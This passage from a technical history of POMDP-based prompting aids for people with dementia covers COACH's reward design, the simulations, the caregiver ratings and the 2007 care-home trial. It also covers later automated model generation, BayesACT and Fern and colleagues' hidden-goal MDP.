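A second ignored prompt lowers it to 0.10, while a successful first prompt would have raised it to 0.67. Each prompt therefore provides evidence about the person as well as moving the task along. The goal is known throughout, and Fern and colleagues later contrasted COACH with their own hidden-goal model on this point.

The aid's information about what is happening at the sink is also uncertain. A camera estimates the position of the hands from skin colour, without a bracelet. Boger and colleagues assumed that it reports the right one of six locations with probability 0.75 and each wrong one with probability 0.05. This is the same accuracy as for the water, but wrong reports are less likely to agree because they are spread over five locations. If the hands stay still, all six locations are equally likely at first and the errors are independent,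 two matching reports raise the probability of the reported location to 98%, compared with 90% for two matching reports about the tap. The error rates were estimates from experience and had not yet been measured.

### What the rewards imply

At each time step, the aid chooses among 20 actions. It can prompt for any of six handwashing steps (water on, wet hands, use soap, rinse, water off, dry hands) at three levels of detail, do nothing, or call the caregiver. Besides the 300 points for clean hands and the penalties of 4, 5 or 7 points per prompt, the aid earns 3 points when the person reaches a step for the first time. If repeats counted, the aid would gain points whenever the person soaped and rinsed their hands again, and it might score well by prompting them to keep repeating those steps.

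The 300 points for finishing outweigh everything else. Leaving aside the discount for delay, a general prompt, which loses 4 points, raises the expected total if it increases the chance of finishing by more than 4/300, or about 1.3 percentage points. The aid could give 42 of the most detailed prompts and still have a positive total if the person finished.

Even so, the computed policy usually starts with a general prompt and becomes more specific only if the person does not respond, because the aid can usually still give a detailed prompt later. Suppose that a general prompt carries a penalty of 4 points and a detailed one 7, and that detailed prompts work 70% of the time. If the aid repeats detailed prompts until one succeeds, the expected penalty is 7/0.7 = 10 points. If it first tries a general prompt that works half the time, the expected penalty is 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 points, so starting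 with the general prompt is better. If the general prompt works only 10% of the time, the expected penalty rises to 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 points, and the aid should start with the detailed one. How much independence the policy leaves the person therefore depends as much on the response probabilities as on the rewards.

Calling the caregiver ends the session, and the model assumes that the caregiver then gets the hands washed. If the call has a penalty of c points, it brings 300 − c for certain. If the aid carries on, it can expect 300p − k, where p is the chance that the person finishes and k is the expected penalty for further prompts. It should therefore call when

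p < 1 − (c − k)/300

With k at 20 points, the aid calls when the chance of success is below 73% if the penalty is 100, and below 23% if the penalty is 250. The penalty therefore determines how often the aid disturbs a relative and how long it leaves a confused person at the sink. Boger, Hoey and colleagues recommend a penalty below the value of finishing, since otherwise the aid would do better to stand idle forever than to call. For the experiments, however, they set the penalty at 1,000 so that the aid would never call, because they wanted to compare it with a human prompter who had nobody to call.

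### Twenty-five million states in an hour

The number of states is the product of the number of values each variable can take, so it grows quickly as variables are added. Without responsiveness and with perfect sensing, the model is an MDP with 25,090,560 states. (Boger, Hoey and colleagues give 22,302,720 in their account of the same work, and penalties of 3, 5 and 7 points for prompts.) Ordinary value iteration would have to store and update a value for every state, and a full table of transition probabilities would need hundreds of trillions of entries for each action.

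Most of those entries would be redundant. For instance, if the system has not yet prompted the person to turn on the water, the chance that they do it does not depend on how detailed the last prompt was. A dynamic Bayesian network, which extends the diagrams used in Lumière over successive time steps, records only the influences that exist. The planning program, SPUDD, stores probabilities and values in decision diagrams, which work like flow charts and merge all the states that lead to the same answer. It found the exact optimal policy in 64 minutes. The 25 million states had only 106,328 distinct values, an average of 236 states per value, and the policy fitted into a diagram with 3,284 branching points.

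Adding responsiveness, with its two values, doubles the number of states to 50,181,120. It also turns the problem into a POMDP, and no exact method could have handled one of this size. The group combined the decision diagrams with Perseus, an approximate method that works on a sample of beliefs instead of all possible ones. Its result was a set of 36 functions, known as α-vectors, each of which gives the value in every state of following one particular plan. The value of a belief b is then

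V(b) = max_i Σ_s b(s) α_i(s)

and the aid takes the first action of the plan that achieves this maximum. Computing the 36 functions took 42.7 hours, 40 times as long as the exact solution of the MDP. All of that work takes place before anyone uses the aid. At the sink, the program only has to update its belief and compare 36 averages.

### How much the POMDP gains

To test whether the POMDP policy justified its longer computation, Boger and colleagues ran it in 500 simulated sessions of 60 time steps. On average, half the sessions simulated a highly responsive person. For comparison, they ran the MDP policy under the same noisy conditions. At each step, they took the action it prescribed for the most likely state, ignoring any uncertainty about the state.

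| Policy | Conditions | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | Perfect sensing, no hidden responsiveness | 134.2 |
| POMDP | Noisy sensing, hidden responsiveness | 100.1 |
| MDP, using the most likely state | Noisy sensing, hidden responsiveness | 95.6 |

Boger and colleagues call the POMDP's lead a significant margin, but it is 4.5 points, slightly more than the penalty for one general prompt and 1.5% of the reward for finishing. They do not report how much scores varied between sessions, and the variation could be large because a session either earns the 300 points for finishing or does not. If the standard deviation were 100 points and each average came from 500 independent sessions, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.3 points, which is larger than the lead. The lead would be more reliable if both policies had faced the same sequence of chance events, but Boger and colleagues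 do not report whether this was the case.

The simulated people also behaved exactly as the planner's model predicted. If a real person behaved differently, the POMDP's estimates of responsiveness could be misleading, and its lead could shrink or disappear. The comparison also does not separate the benefit of allowing for noise from the benefit of estimating responsiveness. The figures support the modest claim that, if the model is right, approximate planning with beliefs is no worse than acting on the most likely state, and probably a little better.

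No policy could achieve a value above 134.2 in the noisy conditions, and the best POMDP policy might fall well below that. The remaining 34 points therefore do not measure how much Perseus lost by approximating, but they suggest that better sensors could help more than better planning. Boger and colleagues mention that a switch on the tap and extra cameras would make perfect sensing a reasonable assumption.

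Hoey, Poupart and colleagues confirm in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (2009) that this POMDP never went beyond simulation. Its successor had only 207,360 states. In 2008, Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues published a trial of COACH with six people with dementia.

### Waiting for a slow responder

The two policies differ most clearly in their timing. Suppose someone has rinsed their hands but has not responded to the aid's prompt, two time steps ago, to dry them. The POMDP policy repeats the prompt if the person is probably highly responsive, and waits if they are probably not. It does the same after asking someone with dry hands to turn off the water. The MDP policy cannot take responsiveness into account, so it repeats the prompt in all these cases and risks annoying someone who was about to act.

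It may seem odd to give less help to the person who responds less, but silence means different things from different people. Suppose that half of all prompts get through and that the rest go unnoticed. A quick person who has taken in a prompt acts within two time steps 90% of the time, and a slow person only 30% of the time. After two steps without a reaction, the probability that the prompt got through is

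0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.09

for the quick person and

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 0.41

for the slow one. The quick person almost certainly needs to hear the prompt again, while the slow one may still be getting round to it. (The 2005 model has no separate variable for whether a prompt got through, but its response probabilities can have a similar effect.) A fixed delay between prompts would be too long for one of these people or too short for the other.

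### Thirty caregivers watch six videos

Before involving patients, the group asked professional caregivers to judge the MDP policy. A researcher with long experience of dementia played the patient in 33 handwashing sessions. In some, a professional caregiver prompted him as she saw fit. In the others, she read the MDP policy's prompts from a screen, so that the voice was the same. An operator typed in the position of the hands and the state of the tap, so the study tested the policy with perfect sensing. It did not test the camera, the POMDP or the estimates of responsiveness.

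One MDP session shows how the policy handles a mistake. The actor turned on the water unprompted after six seconds, then used the soap and rinsed his hands when prompted. When prompted to take the towel, he put on more soap instead. The policy returned to the earlier point in the plan graph, prompted him by name to rinse his hands, and then prompted him again to use the towel. He turned off the water on his own at 160 seconds. The first COACH would have called a caregiver when he used the soap a second time. One rater approved of the policy's response: "Good - caregiver did not correct John, but went back to rinsing prompt."

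The group chose three sessions of each kind for rating. They left out sessions that lasted more than three minutes, showed too much of the actor's face, involved too little prompting or contained distracting behaviour, such as throwing the towel at the caregiver. Thirty professional caregivers watched the six videos without knowing that a computer had chosen any of the prompts. For each video, they rated on a five-point scale whether the prompts identified the right step, had the right amount of detail, allowed enough time and came the right number of times, and how effective the guidance was overall.

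The human prompter did better on all five criteria, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.0001). Boger and colleagues add that the MDP got the higher rating in 28 of 150 comparisons, one for each rater and criterion. The fuller account by Boger, Hoey and colleagues shows that 17 of these 28 were ties:

| Criterion | MDP rated higher | Equal | Human rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right step | 3 | 3 | 24 |
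| Detail | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Time allowed | 4 | 3 | 23 |
| Repetitions | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| Overall effectiveness | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Total | 11 | 17 | 122 |

No rater thought the MDP was more effective overall. The group found the results encouraging because they wanted to relieve caregivers rather than replace them, and an experienced professional is a high standard. But the study did not compare the MDP with the first COACH or with no prompting, so it did not establish whether the MDP was useful. Eleven of the 30 raters recognised that the patient was an actor, and six did not find the scenes believable. Leaving these raters out did not change the pattern.

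The written comments are more informative than the scores, although they concern the human's prompting as well as the machine's. Twenty-two raters commented on the wording and 17 on giving the patient enough time. Thirteen wanted the water turned off before the patient dried his hands, and seven wanted it turned on before he used the soap, because each step then gives a natural hint about the next. The plan graph allows either order, but the group could encourage the order the raters preferred by changing only the response probabilities. Other complaints would have required a different machine. For example, the aid could not hear the patient when he asked where the soap was, and Boger and colleagues suggest borrowing the POMDPs that others had built for spoken dialogue.

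### Learning how people behave

Hand-set probabilities also make it laborious to extend an aid to new tasks. Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, in *POMDP Models for Assistive Technology*, propose a general model that divides the hidden state into the task T, the person's behaviour B and their attitude P, which includes responsiveness, attention and frustration. With A for the aid's action and a prime for the next time step, the transition probabilities become a product of three factors:

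Pr(B′ | B, P, T, A) × Pr(P′ | B′, P, T, A) × Pr(T′ | T, B′)

The aid's action does not appear in the last factor because a prompt affects the task only through what the person does next. Hoey and colleagues argue that ordinary people can describe a task, and that experts can describe attitudes in a way that carries over between tasks. Behaviour is the hardest to describe, because people perform the same step in different ways and change as their health changes.

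They therefore tried to learn behaviour from video. In *Semi-supervised learning of a POMDP model of Patient-Caregiver Interactions*, Hoey, Poupart and colleagues used 17 recordings of one patient washing his hands with prompts from one caregiver. A researcher marked when the hands were wet or dry, when they were dirty, soapy or clean, when the water was running, and what the caregiver did. The program grouped the patient's movements without labels, and the groups usually matched what a person would have chosen: keeping still, using the tap, using the soap, rinsing and drying. On recordings it had not learned from, it was right 91% of the time about whether the hands were wet, 87% about whether they were clean, and 88% about the water. It sometimes mistook rubbing in soap for rinsing because a single overhead camera does not show whether the hands are under the water. One patient is too few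 to show that the method works for others, but the method gives designers a way to replace their guesses about behaviour with evidence.

### Whose reward is it?

Recordings of this kind don't show how many points to deduct for a prompt. Boger and colleagues write that data can supply transition models but not rewards. They based their rewards on brief conversations with caregivers, the trial of the first COACH and the behaviour of many earlier policies. Boger, Hoey and colleagues say more bluntly that they repeatedly changed the numbers and watched simulated sessions until the aid behaved as they wanted.

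The designers started with a picture of good prompting and searched for rewards that would produce it. This reverses the usual order in decision theory, where one states what matters and the planner works out what to do. The policy is optimal for those rewards, but that is no independent reason to think the prompting is good. The planner consistently extends the designers' judgements about a few sessions to 25 million states, too many for anyone to inspect one by one. The policy may be wrong wherever a reward value that looked right in the simulated sessions has effects those sessions did not show.

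Caregivers could supply better numbers, but they find it hard to say how much a half-finished wash is worth compared with a finished one, or how bad a prompt is. Craig Boutilier, a co-author of the paper, had proposed three years earlier to learn a person's utilities through standard gambles, which would ask caregivers for such comparisons. The COACH group instead observed that caregivers often recognise a good policy when they see it, and proposed to show them policies, collect precise criticisms, and adjust the rewards until the optimal policy agreed with the criticisms. They compared this to revealed preference in economics, which infers what people value from what they choose, and to inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had set out in 2000. An inverse reinforcement learner observes behaviour, assumes it is good, and looks for a reward function that would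 make it so.

A single criticism narrows the possibilities without settling them. Suppose that the aid gives a general prompt that raises the chance of finishing by two percentage points, and a caregiver objects that it should have waited. Let R be the reward for finishing and c the penalty for the prompt. Ignoring delay and the small rewards for each step, waiting is better only if

c > 0.02 R

If R stays at 300, the penalty must rise from 4 points to more than 6. Lowering R to below 200 and leaving the penalty at 4 would satisfy this caregiver equally well. Other criticisms would rule out some of these combinations, but multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the best policy, so only the ratios between rewards can be learned. The inference also depends on the response probabilities. If the prompt raised the chance of finishing by five percentage points, the same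 objection would imply a penalty of more than 15 with R at 300. The caregiver may also have objected for a reason the model leaves out, such as the prompt's wording or tone of voice.

The method would recover the caregivers' idea of good prompting, which may differ from the patient's. A caregiver may care most about clean hands and a short session, while the patient may care most about being left alone. Hoey and colleagues, in their general model, plan to elicit rewards from users as well as from experts and caregivers, and they describe the penalty for each prompt as representing people's preference for doing things on their own. But the 2005 aid applies the same penalty to everyone. During a session, it can learn that someone seldom acts on prompts but not that the person dislikes being prompted, because its belief covers the person's responsiveness and not the reward function.

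## 2007 to today: prompting aids tested with patients, and what followed

The 2005 POMDP prompted only simulated people, but in the summer of 2007 its successor, the third version of COACH, prompted six residents of a care home in Toronto.

### A model of hands and attention

The program used a camera above the sink to track both hands and the towel by colour. It tracked each one as a "flock" of five small patches of colour that had to stay close together without bunching up, which let it follow a hand that changed shape or slipped behind the towel. Hoey and colleagues checked 1,300 video frames of one person drying their hands and found that the tracker never lost the towel and misplaced a hand in 2.4% of frames. A simpler method that only looked for the right colours had error rates of 7.4% for the towel and 5.3% for the hands. In longer recordings of two people, the tracker failed in 1.9%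 and 0.8% of frames, and usually recovered within about ten frames.

Video arrives many times a second, but a spoken prompt takes a second or more. COACH therefore updated its belief only when a lasting change in hand position would alter that belief substantially, or when the person had done nothing new for a long time, which it treated as evidence that they had lost track of the task.

The 2005 model had one hidden trait, responsiveness. The new model had three. The person's level of dementia stayed the same for the whole trial, and the model could carry its estimate from one session to the next. Responsiveness, which now covered the kind of prompt a person would act on, could change from day to day. Awareness, meaning whether the person knew what they were doing, could change during a single wash.

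In *Assisting Persons with Dementia during Handwashing*, Hoey, von Bertoldi and colleagues give the rule that connects these traits to behaviour. A person takes the right step if they are aware, or if they are unaware but responsive and get the correct prompt. If a is the probability that they are aware and r the probability that they would respond to this prompt, the prompt raises the chance of the right step from a to a + (1 − a)r. With r at 0.5, the prompt adds 30 percentage points for someone who is probably unaware (a = 0.4), but only 5 for someone who is probably aware (a = 0.9). The reward function also deducted more for prompting an aware person, so both the smaller benefit and the larger penalty made COACH less likely to prompt someone who was probably aware.

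The model also accounted for the effect of COACH's own prompts on the evidence. Someone who takes their hands off the tap unprompted has probably turned on the water, but someone who does so just after a prompt to use the soap may be following the prompt without having turned on the water.

Planning took 42 hours and produced 150 α-vectors. Hoey and colleagues then compared the resulting policy with simpler ones on simulated people, weighting each type of person by how common they expected it to be:

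| Policy | Average value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the person and the task | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| POMDP | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Hand-written thresholds on the belief | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| MDP policy for the most likely state | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Always call the caregiver | −105 | 13 |

Hoey and colleagues report that the POMDP was not significantly better than the thresholds or the MDP policy. With the thresholds, COACH used the same belief as the POMDP and prompted when the person seemed unaware, in the way they seemed most likely to respond to. Long-range planning therefore added only 0.2 points over a short rule using the same belief. For people with the least dementia and full awareness, the thresholds scored 9.8 and doing nothing scored 9.7, compared with 8.3 for the POMDP. The first two scores also exceed the 9.1 for perfect knowledge, which no policy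 should beat on average, so gaps of this size may be partly due to chance.

### Six residents, eight weeks

Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues report the trial in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*. They recruited eight people, but one withdrew because of unrelated health problems and another because her aggressive behaviour raised concerns for her and the caregiver. The other six each washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. The trial had four phases of ten planned sessions each, in the order A1-B1-A2-B2. In the A phases, a caregiver hired for the study stayed with the person and prompted as she normally would. In the B phases, she started the session, left the prompting to COACH and watched from the hallway. She returned if COACH called her or if she thought the person's well-being required it.

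The researchers counted how many of five steps each person completed without human help, and how many times the caregiver had to interact with them. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a standard test of cognitive impairment, has a maximum score of 30. Scores from 10 to 19 indicate moderate dementia and lower scores indicate severe dementia. (The man's average rounds to 20, but the researchers classified him as moderate from his first score of 19.)

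| Participant | Average MMSE score | Steps alone, without COACH | Steps alone, with COACH | Interactions, without COACH | Interactions, with COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 88 | 4 | 0.38 | 1.33 | 15.19 | 15.56 |
| Woman, 89 | 11 | 4.57 | 5.00 | 2.05 | 1.94 |
| Woman, 92 | 12 | 4.10 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| Woman, 87 | 13 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Woman, 73 | 15 | 4.95 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
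| Man, 81 | 20 | 3.60 | 4.53 | 4.10 | 1.33 |

Mihailidis and colleagues report that the five people with moderate dementia completed 11% more steps alone and needed 60% fewer interactions when COACH was on. Their text and group table put the second figure at 66%, but the individual averages give 61%. The 92-year-old woman and the man account for 93% of the fall in interactions. Two of the others could already wash their hands almost perfectly, so COACH had little to improve.

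The 88-year-old woman was the only participant with severe dementia. With COACH she completed an average of 1.33 of the five steps alone, more than three times as many as without it, but she needed just as much help from the caregiver. Her condition worsened during the study. In the first COACH phase she completed a step after five of 33 correct prompts, and in the second after none of 40.

The 89-year-old woman usually skipped the soap. She ignored or politely declined COACH's prompts to use it, and used it only when a human asked. This explains why she needed the caregiver about twice per session in both conditions, but is hard to reconcile with her perfect score for steps completed without human help.

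### What the design can support

In a single-subject design, each person serves as their own comparison. If someone improves when the aid is introduced, gets worse when it is removed and improves again when it returns, practice alone is an unlikely explanation. The man followed this pattern, completing 3.3, 4.1, 3.8 and 4.9 steps alone in the four phases, as did the 92-year-old woman, with 3.6, 5.0, 4.5 and 5.0. These results are good evidence that something about the COACH sessions helped them, but six people are too few to estimate how many others would benefit or predict who would. Within this group, MMSE scores were a poor guide, since the man had the highest score but completed the fewest steps of the five people with moderate dementia.

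The caregiver's role also changed between phases, along with the presence of COACH. In the A phases, she stood beside the person and could prompt whenever she liked, while in the B phases she was in the hallway with instructions to stay out unless needed. Some of the fall in interactions therefore follows from her instructions, because she no longer gave the unnecessary prompts she would have given at the sink. People may also have completed more steps alone because nobody spoke first. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that participants sometimes resumed correctly after a pause longer than most caregivers would tolerate.

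The prompt counts support this explanation. Over roughly 100 COACH sessions, the five people with moderate dementia completed about 46 more steps alone than their A-phase averages would predict. But they completed only 25 steps in response to a correct prompt from COACH. Even if they would otherwise have needed help with all 25, prompts explain only about half of the gain. A caregiver might have produced some of the rest just by waiting longer.

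Separating these effects would require a third condition, in which the caregiver waited in the hallway without COACH. Comparing COACH with a simple prompter that used the threshold rule would show whether the POMDP itself was useful. The 2007 trial only compared the whole system with one caregiver's usual practice, in a care-home washroom where every participant sat in a wheelchair.

### Half of the prompts were wrong

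Mihailidis and colleagues judged 78% of COACH's actions clinically correct. Their counts, which come to 77%, include every time COACH rightly did nothing:

| | The person needed a prompt | The person did not need a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| COACH prompted | 147 | 152 |
| COACH did not prompt | 18 | 433 |

COACH missed only 11% of the errors people made, but just over half of its 299 prompts were false alarms. People ignored most of the prompts, correct or not. They completed the step after 30 of the 147 correct prompts, and reacted in some way to 16 of the 152 false alarms.

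False alarms did more harm than the low response rate suggests. They irritated and confused people and made them less likely to finish even if the next prompt was right. One woman asked COACH what she had done wrong and then told it to shut up. The man followed COACH's prompts more often than anyone else, which made him the most vulnerable to its mistakes. When a false alarm sent him back to a step he had already completed, he became confused and the caregiver had to help him find his place again. A missed error usually ended with a call to the caregiver, which upset people less.

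Of the false alarms, 107 were prompts to use the soap, and 59 of these came after the person had completed all five steps, usually while they were still drying their hands. These late prompts occurred because the designers had let COACH's belief drift slowly from "finished" back to "not washed", so that the system could recover if it wrongly classified the person as finished. Suppose that each update moves 5% of the probability of "finished" back to "not washed", and that the camera supplies no evidence either way. After 14 updates, the probability of "finished" falls from 1 to 0.49, and someone who dries their hands slowly gets a prompt to start again. Mihailidis and colleagues planned to end the guidance once the probability of clean, dry hands passed a threshold.

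COACH could also count a prompt as successful when it had not caused the person's action. In one session, the 89-year-old woman skipped the soap and ignored two prompts to use it, the second with a video demonstration. After about 70 seconds COACH called the caregiver, who got her to use the soap by pointing at it. COACH later prompted her to turn the water on and then off, but each prompt began just as she started to do so anyway. The model counted both prompts as successes. Such coincidences make a person seem more responsive than they are, which makes further prompts seem more useful.

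The model's estimates of dementia raise a similar concern. Hoey and colleagues describe this variable as a measure of how independently someone can wash their hands, not a clinical diagnosis. When they replayed the trial data through the model, it placed five of the six people at the most impaired level with a probability of at least 98%, including the two women who could wash their hands almost perfectly without COACH. It placed only the man at the middle level, although he needed more help than the other people with moderate dementia. This ranking matches the MMSE, on which he scored highest, but not how well people washed their hands. The match with the MMSE also depends on one person, so it gives little support to the group's hope that COACH might one day detect changes in dementia.

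### Writing the model from a task analysis

Specialists had to write the states, probabilities and prompts for each new task, so even a reliable handwashing aid would help only with handwashing. *SN̈AP* (Hoey, Monk and colleagues, 2010) proposes generating the model from a description that a psychologist could produce by watching videos of a person doing the task with help. Hoey, Ploetz and colleagues (2011) published the method in a journal as *Rapid Specification and Automated Generation of Prompting Systems*.

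The psychologist divides the task into small steps and records what the person needs in order to take each one. They may need to recall what they are doing, recognise an object, or see what an object allows them to do, which psychologists call its affordance. Part of the analysis for making tea looks like this:

| Situation | Ability needed | Next behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cup on the tray | See that the cup can go on the work surface | Move the cup |
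| Cup on the work surface, tea box closed | Recall that the box contains teabags; see that it can be opened | Open the box |
| Tea box open | See that a teabag can go into the cup | Put a teabag in the cup |

Software turns each ability into a hidden variable and gives the helper one prompt for it, such as a light shining on the cup to help the person recognise it. Hoey, Monk and Mihailidis, in *People, Sensors, Decisions*, adapt the product of three factors from the earlier general model, with abilities Y in place of attitudes P. B, T and A again stand for behaviour, the task and the helper's action:

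Pr(Y′ | Y, A) × Pr(B′ | Y′, B, T, A) × Pr(T′ | B′, T, A)

A prompt restores an ability, the ability makes a behaviour possible, and the behaviour changes the task. This structure is the same for every task, so the designer only has to supply the table rows, the sensors and a few probabilities.

Hoey, Monk and colleagues based their tea model on videos of a woman with Alzheimer's disease in her own kitchen. They tested it in a laboratory kitchen with two volunteers, who were told to wait for prompts at certain points. The system gave 21 prompts, of which 16 were appropriate. One error occurred when a volunteer opened and closed the tea box between two sensor readings, so the program missed it. The model assumed that the lid sensor missed only 0.1% of openings, while the teabag sensor missed a bag in the cup 75% of the time. The system therefore gave more weight to the lid sensor, calculated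 that the cup was probably empty, and prompted the volunteer to find the tea box.

Bayes' rule shows how much the assumed miss rate matters. Suppose the odds that the bag is in the cup start at 1:1, and the teabag sensor gives a false report 1% of the time. Its report multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.01 = 25, but the lid sensor's silence multiplies them by about 0.001, which leaves odds of about 40:1 against. If the designers had assumed the lid sensor missed 10% of openings, the odds would have been 2.5:1 in favour, and the prompt would have been much less likely.

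Converting the psychologist's table into a POMDP still required an expert. *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (Grześ, Hoey and colleagues, 2012) automated this step with a database that a designer fills in. The software checks the entries for conflicts. For example, if a person with dirty hands could start with either the tap or the soap, the software has the designer enter a probability for each. In the paper's handwashing model, the probabilities were 65% for the tap and 35% for the soap.

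The designer also enters the chance of gaining or losing each ability. In the handwashing model, a person who does not recognise the tap regains that ability with probability 0.5 at each step, and one who does recognise it loses the ability with probability 0.1. If the chance that the person recognises the tap now is 0.3, it rises to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62 without a prompt and to 0.95 with one. Prompts nearly always work in the model, but people in the 2007 trial completed a step after only one in five correct prompts.

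A biomedical engineer with little experience of POMDPs needed about six hours to model a factory task in which a worker with Down's syndrome packed sweets into a box. Grześ and colleagues compare this with more than six months for the hand-built handwashing model. The comparison exaggerates the time saved, because the six months included working out how to build such a model at all, and the engineer could start from a structure that others had spent years developing.

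The designer still had to adjust the rewards by hand. In simulation, the handwashing aid gave one more prompt after the person had finished. At a 93% probability that the task was complete, prompting had a value of 350.456 and doing nothing 350.349. Raising the penalty for that prompt from 0.5 to 0.55 fixed the problem in simulation. But when the designer played a person with dementia at a real sink, the aid again gave an unnecessary final message, and Grześ and colleagues suggest raising the penalty a little more. The 2005 group had chosen its rewards in the same way. Grześ and colleagues did not test the generated models with patients, and describe such trials as an eventual goal that would take much more work.

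The same structure suits tasks where the helper does more than prompt. Hoey, Monk and Mihailidis describe a robotic arm for stroke patients that sets how far the person should reach and against how much resistance. The hidden variables include fatigue and how quickly the person is improving. In a two-week pilot with one patient, the therapist agreed with 94% of the robot's decisions about distance and 90% of those about resistance, but only 43% of its decisions to stop. The robot chose to stop for rest more often than the therapist would have, and a higher penalty for stopping could change this.

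### Matching the prompt to the person

The woman who refused the soap understood COACH's request, but she may have objected to taking instructions from a machine or to the way it addressed her. A model of memory and attention cannot explain either objection. From 2013, Jesse Hoey, Tobias Schröder and Areej Alhothali developed BayesACT, a POMDP that chooses how to speak to someone based on that person's sense of their own identity.

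BayesACT builds on affect control theory, a sociological theory of how people try to keep events consistent with their sense of themselves and others. The theory describes each identity and action by three numbers, for how good, how powerful and how active it seems. An event can leave an impression that differs from a person's settled feelings about who they are. The theory measures the mismatch, called deflection, as

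D = Σ_i (f_i − τ_i)²

where f_i is the settled feeling on each scale and τ_i is the impression left by the event. The full calculation covers everyone involved in the event and what they do, but a single number can illustrate the idea. Suppose that a retired manager rates her own power at 1.5. A blunt order makes her feel like someone with a power of −0.5, which contributes (1.5 + 0.5)² = 4 to the deflection. A respectful request leaves her at 1 and contributes only 0.25. According to the theory, people act to reduce deflection, so she is more likely to resist the order. Someone who thinks of herself as dependent may find a firm instruction more natural.

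BayesACT cannot observe the person's identity, so it maintains a belief about it and revises that belief after each reaction. Combined with COACH, it would choose the tone of the prompt, while the handwashing model would choose the step. This addresses a gap in COACH, whose recordings had fixed wording and whose responsiveness variable treated a refusal much like a failure to notice. But the developers showed the effect on handwashing with simulated people who followed the theory. Such a simulation can show that the planner works as intended, but not that a change of tone would have persuaded the woman to use the soap.

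### Prompting aids since the trials

Mihailidis and colleagues planned to start a larger and longer trial in people's own homes in 2009. A May 2010 review of the project by Hoey, Monk and Mihailidis described only one patient trial of the POMDP system, the one with six people. It is unclear whether the home trials ever took place, and whether any prompting aid in use in 2026 still plans with a POMDP.

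Research on the prompts themselves has continued. Harris's 2024 paper, *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia*, reported an experiment on everyday activities at home that examined the form of the prompt, how finely to divide the task, and how to support the person's attention. COACH's designers had added video demonstrations after an earlier study found them useful, and had adjusted the wording to follow recommendations from research on caregiver communication. They made these choices before planning began. Because a planner can choose only among the prompts it has, better prompts would help both a POMDP and a simple rule.

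Language models could remove some of COACH's other limits, since they can vary the wording of a prompt and respond when a person asks where the soap is. They would not by themselves prevent its most common error, which was prompting people to use the soap when they did not need the prompt. Preventing that error requires an accurate record of what the person has already done, and a reason for the system not to prompt when that record is uncertain.

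## 2006 and 2007: the hidden-goal Markov decision process

COACH had only one task, so its designers could build handwashing into the model and leave the person's mental state uncertain. A helper in a kitchen or on a computer, by contrast, can often see everything that has happened so far but not what the person is trying to achieve. Alan Fern, Sriraam Natarajan, Kshitij Judah and Prasad Tadepalli, at Oregon State University, published a general model of this problem in 2006 and 2007 under the name "assistant POMDP". They restated it in a 2014 journal article as the hidden-goal Markov decision process (HGMDP). They wanted a task-independent method in which a designer would describe the task and the person, and a planner would work out when and how to help, even in situations the designer had not foreseen.

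### The nine parts of the model

An HGMDP is a tuple ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩. The doorman game, one of the group's three tests, illustrates what each part does. A player walks through a grid of 49 cells to fetch something, such as wood, food or gold. Some cells are blocked, and the player must open a door to move between cells. An open door closes after one time step, so at most one is open at a time.

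| Part | Meaning | In the doorman game |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | The player's cell and the open door, if any: 49 × 5 = 245 states |
| G | Possible goals, a finite set | Wood, food, gold and so on |
| A | The person's actions | Open any of four doors, move in any of four directions, pick something up |
| A′ | The helper's actions | Open any of four doors, or do nothing |
| T(s, g, a, s′) | Probability that action a leads from s to s′ when the goal is g | A move succeeds if the door is open |
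| R(s, g, a) | Reward for action a in state s when the goal is g | −1 when the player opens a door, otherwise 0 |
| π(a \| s, g) | Probability that a person with goal g takes action a in state s | Mostly steps along short routes to the goal |
| I_S | Distribution of starting states | Always the centre cell |
| I_G | Distribution of goals | The program picks a goal at random |

Each episode begins with a state drawn from I_S and a goal drawn from I_G. The person and the helper then take turns until one of them reaches a goal state or time runs out. The total reward sums the rewards for both parties' actions, judged from the person's point of view. The helper has to maximise the expected total, and its policy must depend on the whole history, since any earlier move may be evidence about the goal.

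Fern and colleagues let T depend on the goal mainly to allow for communication. A door opens in the same way whatever the person wants, but if the person can say something, the state afterwards includes what they said, which depends on their goal.

If the helper knew the goal g, it would face an ordinary MDP, which Fern and colleagues call M(g). One step in M(g) is the helper's action a′ followed by the person's reply, so the probability of getting from s to s″ is

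T_g(s, a′, s″) = Σ_s′ T(s, g, a′, s′) Σ_a π(a | s′, g) T(s′, g, a, s″)

An HGMDP is a collection of MDPs, one for each goal, that share the same states. Each episode takes place entirely in one of these MDPs, and the helper doesn't know which one at the start.

In the 2007 version, Fern and colleagues count costs instead of rewards and let the helper take several actions in a row. The person acts only when the helper chooses to do nothing, so the cost of doing nothing is the expected cost of the person's next action.

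### What the model takes for granted

The helper sees the state of the world and every action the person takes. Only the goal is hidden, and it does not change during an episode. In informal trials before the 2006 paper, players changed their goals partway through, so Fern and colleagues assigned the goals in their experiments instead of letting players choose. This made the experiments fit the model, but it also removed a difficulty that any helper outside the laboratory would face. The Lumière group had dealt with changing goals by giving older evidence less weight.

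The person follows π, which depends only on the current state and the goal. They may act badly, since π need not be optimal, but they have no memory and no opinion about the helper. The journal article describes the person as "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant". A player can still react to a door the helper has opened, because the open door is part of the state. But suppose two routes to the gold are equally short, and one of them also leads to the food. A player who knew the helper was watching might take the other route to make the goal clear. In an HGMDP, a player will take that route only if π already favours it for some other reason.

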